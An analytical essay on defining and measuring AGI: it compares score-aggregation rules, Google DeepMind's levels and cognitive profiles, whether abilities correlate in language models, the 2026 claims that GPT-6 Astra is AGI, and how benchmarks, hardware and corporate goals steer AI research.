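Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile of ten domain scores alongside the total, because the total can hide a severe weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%, but a kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, traces the problem to the average itself, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. If any score is zero, the product is zero. Both are cases of the *generalised mean*:

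M<sub>p</sub> = ( (s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n )<sup>1/p</sup>

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and p = −1 gives the harmonic mean. Lowering p gives the weakest scores more weight, until only the lowest one matters.

| Scores in the ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
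| 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% in nine, 1% in one | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 100% in nine, 50% in one | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| 90% in all ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For the system with amnesia, a score of zero is a better measure of generality than 90%. "General" describes a range of abilities, and a system that can't retain anything new lacks one that most long tasks depend on. For example, it might know the law perfectly but be unable to remember its client from one day to the next.

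But the geometric mean is a strange measure of progress. Raising the missing ability from 0% to 1% adds 63 points to the total, and raising it the rest of the way adds only 37. The result also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined memory storage and memory retrieval, GPT-5 would have scored 4 out of 20 for memory, and its geometric mean would have been about 54% instead of zero. A blind adult would score at or near zero overall, because visual processing is one of the ten domains.

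Fourati tries to avoid choosing a single rule by averaging M<sub>p</sub> over all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. Because a single zero would reduce some of these means to zero, the calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. With that replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. The system with nine full marks and a zero would have a geometric mean of 25%, but replacing the zero with a billionth instead would lower it to 13%, even though the system's abilities would be the same.

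Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% and 18% depending on the model version. This is weak support, because the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 5 would be nearly an AGI, because it has since scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes thresholds instead of a mean. It groups tests into families of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and takes a system's worst result within each family. The system reaches a given level only if it meets that level's threshold in every family. This seems to fit the word "general" best, since skill in mathematics can't make up for having no memory, and a tiny improvement near zero doesn't raise the system's level. Someone still has to set the thresholds and decide which families are essential. The example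 of the blind adult shows that not every ability on a list can be essential, though there is a much stronger case for requiring long-term memory than sight.

Under any of these rules, a system gets 100% only if it has full marks everywhere, so the choice of rule doesn't change what Hendrycks and colleagues count as AGI, but it does affect claims about how close a system is. The subtitle of *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes us as "already halfway to AGI". In a note accompanying the essay, Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will reach an AGI Score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system could reach 95% with half marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else. Points also don't measure difficulty. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, mostly in reasoning, mathematics, hearing,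 vision, and reading and writing, but none in memory storage.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published two schemes of its own. In the *Levels of AGI* framework of 2023, Morris and colleagues use a grid to rate a system's performance and whether it is narrow or general. Performance runs from level 0 (no AI) through emerging, competent, expert and virtuoso to level 5 (superhuman), where a system outperforms everyone. A virtuoso system must reach at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, listing Deep Blue as virtuoso narrow AI and virtuoso AGI as not yet achieved.

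This grid can record that Deep Blue was extremely good at chess without implying anything about its intelligence in general. The framework treats autonomy separately, whereas OpenAI's Charter makes it part of the definition of AGI. Treating it separately seems right, since a system can be very capable and still act only when someone asks it to.

The levels did not specify how to measure a system's distance from general intelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Co-author Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as success across all computable environments, but this paper uses humans as the standard.

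One framework divides human thinking into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic faculties. The list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science as well as the statistical analysis of test scores.

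Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay secret so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. For each faculty, the system's score is the percentage of those people it outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score.

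So far, the only profiles are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They are working with academics to develop new ones.

| | Levels of AGI (2023) | Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Burnell and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Skilled adults | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A representative sample of adults with secondary education |
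| Result | A level of performance, either narrow or general | Ten scores and a total | Ten percentiles and no total |
| Examples | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | GPT-4, GPT-5 | Imaginary systems only |

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts, including Hendrycks's, lack robust comparisons with human performance. This is a fair criticism of a score whose 100% mark rests on judgement. Percentiles also need careful interpretation. Most people would not match one of the imaginary systems, which is above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would do so. Human abilities do correlate, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, the figure would be about one in eleven, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

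The two ten-part schemes also treat tools differently. If a model saves notes on every conversation and searches them the next day, it might do well on memory under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, because they would usually test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They admit that this is like calling someone more intelligent because she has a calculator, and that tools can spoil some tests, as internet access would spoil a test of historical knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a contortion, because they don't think searching documents can replace a memory that learns from experience. Yet many of their sample tasks for memory storage reach back only a few days, such as recalling an address mentioned earlier the same day or the main conflict in a film shown last weekend, and the notes might be enough for those. To exclude the notes, Hendrycks and colleagues would need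 harder tasks, such as applying months of experience to a new case, or a rule about how the system gets its answers.

### Whether human abilities hang together in machines

IQ tests are useful partly because human abilities correlate. If an applicant does well on a reasoning test, an employer has some reason to expect her to learn new procedures quickly. A profile of human abilities would be similarly informative about machines if the same abilities correlated in machines.

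Researchers have looked for a general factor in language models by treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Most find one strong factor, but a 2023 study of 29 models found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, the largest of which accounted for only 33% of the variation that the tests shared. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts that study and a 2024 one by Ilić and Gignac, in which a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences in benchmark scores. Ilić and Gignac's study covered 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with signs of up to two further factors. Krakauer reports 90% for 19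 models on five benchmarks. These four single-factor figures all exceed the 40–60% typical of people, so in Spearman's statistical sense the models in those studies have more general intelligence than people do.

But newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so their scores on different tests would correlate even without a shared underlying ability. Similarly, if you tested children aged five to fifteen, their vocabulary would correlate with their running speed, because older children do better at both. Krakauer removed this effect by subtracting the score that each model's release date would predict, and the main factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining differences. Even that may not reflect one underlying ability. Models released at the same time differ in size and in the computing power used to train them, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that many capabilities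 rise with training computation. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac themselves thought that the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence.

A strong common factor is also compatible with an extremely uneven profile. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in remembering past conversations, the correlation is perfect, but every model is far worse at remembering. Correlations show whether the models that are better at one thing are also better at another, but not whether any model is good at both.

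Such an analysis can't include long-term memory storage if every model scores zero on it, because a score that never varies can't correlate with anything. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. These overlap heavily with the domains where GPT-5 did best, so we can learn little from the strong factor about the abilities that language models lack.

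Some evidence suggests that the boundaries between abilities also differ. After removing the main factor, Krakauer found that school arithmetic correlated positively with programming (0.53) and competition mathematics with advanced science (0.59), while arithmetic and science correlated negatively (−0.80). Hendrycks and colleagues, following human psychology, put arithmetic and harder mathematics in one domain. Krakauer's sample is only 19 models, and the negative correlations need particular caution. Removing a factor that affects five tests about equally leaves correlations that average roughly −0.25 whatever the tests measure, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are therefore more informative than the number of negative ones.

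Krakauer also suggests that the common factor has weakened since models began to reason at length before answering. Its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes much further, presenting as a theorem the claim that a general factor in language models has nothing in common with human *g*. The theorem attributes the machine factor to training data, architecture, prompts and the way models split up text, but listing these causes doesn't prove that none of them has a human counterpart. Training data, for instance, might work like schooling. The paper also treats it as suspicious that eight models all got perfect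 scores on a 50-question knowledge test, and calculates that the odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 10<sup>120</sup>. That calculation only rules out guessing, since eight models that knew the answers would also get perfect scores, as is normal when a test is saturated.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the charge that machine abilities are too uneven for a human framework. They test narrow abilities separately because a machine may make up for a weakness with a strength, which hides the weakness. They argue that these workarounds mislead people into thinking that intelligence is too uneven to understand. Burnell and colleagues answer that they measure what a system can do and take no position on how it does it. They expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to machines, and that machines will have abilities missing from the researchers' list. They mention lidar,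 which senses distance with laser light, and note that a system may not need every human sense to behave intelligently.

These replies work if the profile is a checklist. Someone who wants a machine with the full range of human abilities can test for each one, whether or not they correlate. But the checklist then gets little support from the research behind CHC theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the most empirically validated model of human cognition. That research shows which abilities vary separately among people, not whether the same ten categories suit machines or whether a machine that scores high in nine will do passably in the tenth. A tester has to measure every ability directly and check that each task measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to find out how each faculty affects performance on real tasks.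 They expect, for example, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects, but nobody has yet used their framework to test this on a real system.

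## Why the definitions disagree, and what that does to a claim of success

In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute Turing tests, interrogators could not reliably tell GPT-5 from a person. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model an AGI Score of 57%, including zero for long-term memory storage. Both results can be correct, because seeming human in a short chat and remembering last week's chat are different abilities. Further tests of GPT-5 would not show which ability matters more for intelligence.

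### A word that praises as it describes

Philosophers call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates. Calling a soldier brave describes how he acts in danger and also approves of it. Calling a patient healthy likewise reports facts about a body and implies that it is good for a body to be like that. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) treat intelligence as a thick concept too. They draw on Alexandrova and Fabian for the comparison with health and well-being. They cite Cave, and an earlier paper by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, for the complaint that researchers sidestep the evaluative side of intelligence.

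If they are right, anyone who defines intelligence also chooses which abilities to value. A nurse's skill at calming frightened patients, for example, gets a different weight under each definition, and nobody found those weights by studying intelligence. Under the definition in OpenAI's Charter, the skill counts for whatever hospitals will pay for it. It counts for nothing in ARC-AGI-3, and in Legg and Hutter's formula its weight depends on the length of the shortest program that simulates a frightened patient.

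In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, argues that the Charter's definition favours economic productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement. She asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

Choosing which abilities count as intelligence depends on values, but measuring those abilities can still be factual. For example, whether GPT-5 remembers yesterday's draft doesn't depend on how important anyone thinks memory is.

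Statistics alone can't settle which definition of intelligence to use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the psychologists Warne and Burningham, who favour a purely statistical definition, something like Spearman's *g*, because cultural definitions of intelligence vary. But factor analysis can only find what the chosen tests have in common, and somebody has already decided to test vocabulary and not the ability to calm patients. AI researchers can borrow psychologists' tests, but psychologists have no settled account of what those tests measure.

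### Eight senses of "general"

The word "general" is just as troublesome. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers have meant by it, and a robot test from November 2026 shows how much those meanings differ. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. It played a toy piano and used an abacus, but it did not get any laundry into the washing machine. The verdicts in the table are interpretations of that report.

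| Sense of "general" | GPT-6.2 Astra in the robot test |
|---|---|
| Performs a variety of tasks | Partly: piano, abacus and warehouse navigation, but no laundry |
| Can learn any task, as opposed to performing many set ones | Doubtful: five practice runs did not get it to load the laundry |
| Copes with tasks or data it has not seen | Partly: the scenes were new, but it had practised the tasks |
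| Handles many kinds of data | Yes: it works from a camera and writes computer code |
| Performs in ways that surprise people | Depends on who is watching |
| Pursues a variety of goals | Yes, though the testers set all of them |
| Accepts problems stated in a general language | Yes: testers could tell it that a dish was fragile, though it still broke one |
| Has a general internal representation | Unknown: the test records only behaviour |

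Two observers could agree on every entry and still disagree about whether the model is general. Some entries may also depend on the equipment. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, better control software raised Astra's success rate at standing three bottles upright from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, with no change to the model.

Google DeepMind's levels rate how general a system is separately from how good it is. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks people now confuse the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with those early models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, who belonged to the early AGI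 community, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the whole internet before it could do anything. His objection is about how efficiently a system learns, so it doesn't contradict the claim that language models can take on almost any request.

### Moving the goalposts

Even people who agree on a concept can choose a test that doesn't measure it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their final classifications often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Anyone who scored only the final classifications would have credited the models with human judgement.

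Researchers often discover a fault like this only after a machine has passed the test. They then propose a harder one, and the machine's supporters accuse them of moving the goalposts. The accusation is sometimes fair, because people who are unwilling to accept that a machine could be intelligent can always find something it hasn't done yet. But researchers can also learn something about the test from a pass. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, judged the Turing test insufficient partly because language models could already pass some versions of it.

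One way to tell a fair objection from an excuse is to ask whether it would have made sense before the machine passed. Block published his argument against the Turing test in 1981, when no machine was close to passing, so it can't have been an excuse. When the best systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warned that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. An objection deserves less trust if it appears only after a pass and doesn't specify which ability the old test missed.

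Definitions can also change in ways that make success easier to claim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that some accounts have weakened AGI to mean good benchmark scores, or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They are partly right, though there was hardly an official standard to weaken. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), Shane Legg suggested the term to colleagues who needed a title for a book. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997, in a little-noticed article about automated weapons and the risks of technology.

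### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there", but left readers to decide whether the model qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. The company's launch posts gave benchmark results and did not use the term.

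Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This financial interest doesn't make Huang's claim false, but it is a reason to ask what he meant by AGI, which he did not define.

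Huang had offered one in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) contrasted this claim with research papers that disagreed. According to R&D World, Huang had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia. If AGI already existed in March, it couldn't also have arrived in September, unless Huang had changed what he meant by it.

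Brockman's standard is less precise. The Next Web attributes to him a definition that OpenAI also uses, "systems generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans that means, what they are supposed to be worse at, and what tools the system may use. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Brockman had said in the spring that AGI would still be uneven, and that OpenAI's models failed at some very basic tasks. He and Walsh could therefore agree about what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

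The consultancy Forrester did better than Brockman or Huang in one respect, because it had published its criteria in August 2025, so its claim can be checked. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester judges Astra by its capacity to learn, to collaborate and to build its own tools, and places it at the first of four stages. But a system at that stage only has to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", which fits poorly with calling it general. Forrester also concedes that what Astra learned in the ARC games disappeared at the end of the run.

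### Which tests Astra has taken

The AGI Society, an association of researchers that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares the evidence on Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The paper starts from the position that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

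Astra's clearest success is ARC-AGI-3, which it saturated using OpenAI's harness. OpenAI also reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These benchmarks don't define a score at which a system becomes an AGI, so there is no basis for calling the first result a pass and the last a failure.

For other tests, such as Turing's imitation game and the *Lovelace test*, the comparison has to rely on evidence from earlier GPT systems. A system passes the Lovelace test by creating something that its designers can't explain through its design. This test made sense when designers wrote every rule themselves. But developers of language models often can't explain a model's mistakes, so a system might pass without being creative.

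The AGI Society also distinguishes what each system did. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. If a company may combine the achievements of several systems, it can claim AGI even if none of them is general.

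According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the AGI Society concluded that the published evidence does not yet justify saying Astra has reached AGI. This is a modest conclusion, because Astra might still pass the tests that nobody has run on it.

Later evidence suggests that GPT-6 Astra would probably have failed one of the proposed tests, the *coffee test*, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* explains. Astra was among the nine models in the November robot test, where it scored 46.1 out of 100. None of the nine loaded any laundry, and between them they placed only five dishes in a dishwasher rack in 90 trials. However, the kitchen was simulated, and the robot's controls may have been at fault.

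Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on a set of ten tasks that does have a pass mark. Success at eight would count as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game and writing a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines. Three of them call for Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, gleem quotes Marcus as writing after Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Astra's results in the ARC games are relevant to the video-game task, but those games are small puzzles on a grid.

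Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus co-signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which compares machines with a well-educated adult, and then answered Huang with ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The dates don't support the accusation, since the bet that set the tasks was made at the end of 2024 and the definition dates from October 2025. But Forrester has a point about how hard the tasks are. A system that does everything except the three prize-winning tasks gets seven out of ten and fails. Nearly every human would fail too, so the tasks can't define human-level intelligence, though a machine that passed would be remarkable by almost anyone's standard.

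### The argument that AGI came earlier

Seven months before Astra, four academics at American universities published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in *Nature* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They concluded that artificial systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

Chen and colleagues look for a range of evidence rather than one decisive test. Erika Johnson, of the University of California San Diego, summarises it as three increasingly demanding tiers. The first includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the best language models meet the first two. They don't require the third,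 because hardly any people meet it and we don't doubt that people have general intelligence.

This is a good reason not to demand a Nobel Prize. The comparison with people is less convincing when it is used to infer other abilities from a strong result. A student who wins a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly remember yesterday's lesson, but GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and a zero for long-term memory storage. Chen and colleagues could answer that many features of human thinking are inessential to general intelligence, and a person with amnesia can be highly intelligent. But accepting that answer requires deciding which abilities are essential, which is partly a decision about values.

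Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that Chen and colleagues mistake success on benchmarks for flexible competence, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They appeal to the original meaning of AGI and cite Legg and Hutter's definition. That definition supports their demand for a wide range of environments, but it ignores the underlying processes they are concerned with. Their list of what models lack, including persistent goals and long-horizon reasoning, predates Astra and needs checking against newer systems.

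*Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question than to the evidence, and points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". The slip matters because people have general intelligence in varying degrees, while AGI has become the name of a milestone on which companies have based contracts and forecasts. A machine could have a fair amount of general intelligence without having reached any particular milestone.

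### Steering towards a distant region

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks the field can make progress towards AGI even though the target is so vague. He compares AGI to a distant region whose direction is clear until one arrives. A traveller leaving Lisbon for Central Europe knows to go east, even though geographers dispute which countries belong to it.

A more exact version of the comparison has two towns 100 kilometres apart, each of which some people regard as the true centre of the region. For a traveller 1,000 kilometres away, the towns lie about 6 degrees apart, so she can ignore the dispute when choosing her direction. From 100 kilometres away the angle is about 53 degrees, and from halfway between the towns they lie in opposite directions.

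AI research seems to have reached the stage where the choice of definition affects what to work on. When machines could barely hold a conversation, better language and better learning were progress by most definitions. Now someone who accepts the AGI Score should work on long-term memory, someone who accepts the coffee test should work on robot hands, and Bach would want models that learn far more from much less data.

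Irving's defence is therefore an effective reply to critics who say that researchers can't pursue what they can't define. It works best when the rival definitions lie in roughly the same direction. It would have been little help in the 2000s, when many AGI researchers and the mainstream disagreed about which direction research should take.

The defence doesn't cover a claim that AGI has arrived. People can be expected to argue about any machine near a vague threshold, whichever side the machine is on, so the most one can infer from the dispute over Astra is that it isn't so far past the threshold that every definition includes it. Huxiu infers too much when it argues that the dispute itself proves AGI isn't here, on the grounds that the dispute would have ended if a machine had really crossed the threshold.

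Vagueness also makes success easier to claim. Suppose there are five definitions of AGI and a new model has a 30% chance of meeting each, independently of the others. The model then has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>) of meeting at least one. Real definitions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company can still announce success more easily if it chooses its definition after seeing the results than if it chooses beforehand.

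## How the field's goals are set in practice, and the case against AGI as the single goal

A definition of AGI can give researchers a reason to work on one problem rather than another, but few choose their problems that way. They look for problems they can publish on, get funding for and tackle with the computers they have. Thousands of such choices set the field's direction, even if nobody asked whether it was a good one.

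### How a score becomes the aim

Until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged one another's work much as other basic scientists do. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call this *organic evaluation*. A few colleagues review a paper, other researchers take up its ideas or ignore them, and after some years researchers form a view of how much the paper mattered, weighing accuracy against novelty, cost, theoretical importance and much else. The process is slow, and outside funders can't easily tell whether the research is making progress. American government funders had given AI large grants with little oversight, and they cut back when the field's rival camps failed to deliver what they had promised.

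According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the replacement came from DARPA, which funds research for the American military and had the authority and money to make its "Common Task Framework" the new norm. A benchmark of this kind consists of a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, programs learn to recognise handwritten digits, and the metric is the share of evaluation images they get right. Koch and Peterson call this *formal evaluation*. It reduces the many values of organic evaluation to one or a few, but lets everyone see at once who is ahead.

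The funders deliberately chose a few useful tasks that were easy to score, because they wanted systems with military and commercial uses. Choosing those tasks did not amount to deciding what the whole field should aim at, but they became the field's goals largely because of how scientists make careers.

Suppose a doctoral student can spend the year tuning a proven method, with an 80% chance of slightly beating the record on a benchmark. She could instead develop a new method that has a 5% chance of beating it this year but might be far better in ten years. If the leading conferences only accept papers that beat the record, she should tune the proven method. Her colleagues face the same choice, so they may all do the same, even if they all wish somebody would try something new. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson on the result: "the safest research choice becomes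 incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones".

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020. The study covered 43,140 papers, according to Koch's 2023 summary. One of its measures was the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally often and approaches 1 if nearly everyone uses the same dataset.

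Concentration makes results easier to compare, but it also makes the field's direction depend on which datasets happened to become popular. Say method A scores 90, 80 and 70 on three datasets, and method B scores 85, 85 and 75. Researchers would pursue A if the field had settled on the first dataset, but B if it had settled on either of the others. *Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should value ideas over leaderboard gains. It cites evidence that this "benchmark lottery" is real, that a method's superiority often depends more on the test set than on the method, and that small gains can disappear when researchers rerun the same method with different random starting values.

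A popular benchmark begins to act as a goal for the field once people describe it as a measure of something broad, such as vision or general intelligence. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) describe how a few influential benchmarks came to stand for milestones on the way to flexible, general AI. They object that these benchmarks lack construct validity as broad measures of progress. When a program gets better at labelling one collection of photographs, it takes a further argument to show that this is progress in vision or towards general intelligence, and researchers competing for the top score have little reason to make that argument.

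### Hardware, data and money

The available computers also favour some ideas over others. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The standard example is deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons. Training consists mostly of a huge number of multiplications that a computer can do at the same time. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be very good at this. Researchers had neglected deep learning for decades before it took off in the 2010s, when they ran it on these chips.

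Hardware can make a good method look bad. Suppose two methods reach the same result. Method A needs 100 hours of calculation on a current chip. Method B needs half as many calculations, but the chip performs them at a tenth of the speed, so B takes 500 hours. B then looks five times as expensive, and nobody will design a chip for it while so few people use it. Hooker expects this problem to grow, because chips designed especially for AI make it more expensive to pursue methods they don't suit. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to text generation. Current hardware suits the transformer, the design behind most large language models, so companies may neglect text diffusion, a different method that might turn out better in the long run.

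Suiting the available hardware is a real advantage for a company with a product to release next year, since a method that nobody can afford to run is of no use. This argument is less convincing for a research field, which is supposed to find out what might work on machines that don't exist yet. Even *Beyond Moore's Law* describes the hardware lottery as double-edged, because concentrating on what current machines do well can speed up progress.

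Strictly speaking, hardware affects the choice of methods, not goals, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Deep learning models score better when developers make them larger, so benchmarks that reward accuracy favour whoever can afford the largest model. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, several other approaches, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014, and Koch and Peterson partly blame narrow benchmarks. They also conclude that large technology companies, by paying for ever more data and computing power, began to replace governments as the most important outsiders directing the field.

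University researchers had little chance of competing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that even top universities have only a fraction of the computing power that many companies use. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) adds in its report on the future of AI research that more and more researchers work for companies because the hardware is there. Those companies can then decide what the researchers work on. The data a company already has also affects what gets studied. Salvaggio (2025) argues in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that funded research stays tied to consumer data and social media metrics because they are plentiful and easy to get, whether or not they help with the problems that matter most.

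### What the leading companies say they are building

A company that controls a large share of the computing power can also set a goal for the field just by announcing it. Several have announced AGI, or something like it, as their goal, but they describe quite different things. The table's two definitions by individual executives come from Salvaggio.

| Company | Stated target | What decides whether it is reached |
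|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Charter, 2018) | Autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Paid work |
| Google DeepMind (Levels of AGI, 2023) | A series of levels, from emerging to superhuman | Comparison with skilled adults |
| Anthropic (its chief executive, Dario Amodei) | A system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" | Comparison with the best scientists and writers |
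| Microsoft AI (its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman) | A system that can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 | Profit |

These targets favour different research. A system that could plan and carry out experiments in biology would be a big step towards Amodei's target. It would be a much smaller step towards OpenAI's, because biologists do only a small part of the world's paid work. A system that ran a successful online shop might meet Suleyman's target but none of the others.

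Only OpenAI's entry comes from an actual mission statement. The company's full mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which ties the goal of benefiting everyone to AGI specifically. OpenAI's staff can debate how AGI should benefit people within this mission, but someone who thinks other kinds of AI would benefit people more is questioning the mission itself.

Announcements like these attract money and political support. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, attended the White House launch of Stargate, a programme to build data centres. He told President Trump to expect AGI within his term and artificial superintelligence after that, according to *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025). The announcements also influence who joins the field. Salvaggio suggests that people who think AGI impossible or undesirable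 rarely train for a career in building it. If so, we should expect broad support for the goal inside the companies that pursue it, so that support is weak evidence that the goal is a good one.

### What researchers value and what they say they want

The way researchers justify their work can show what they value. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines the justifications given in 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labeled more than 3,500 sentences in all with the values they appealed to (Birhane, *Automating Ambiguity*, thesis, 2022).

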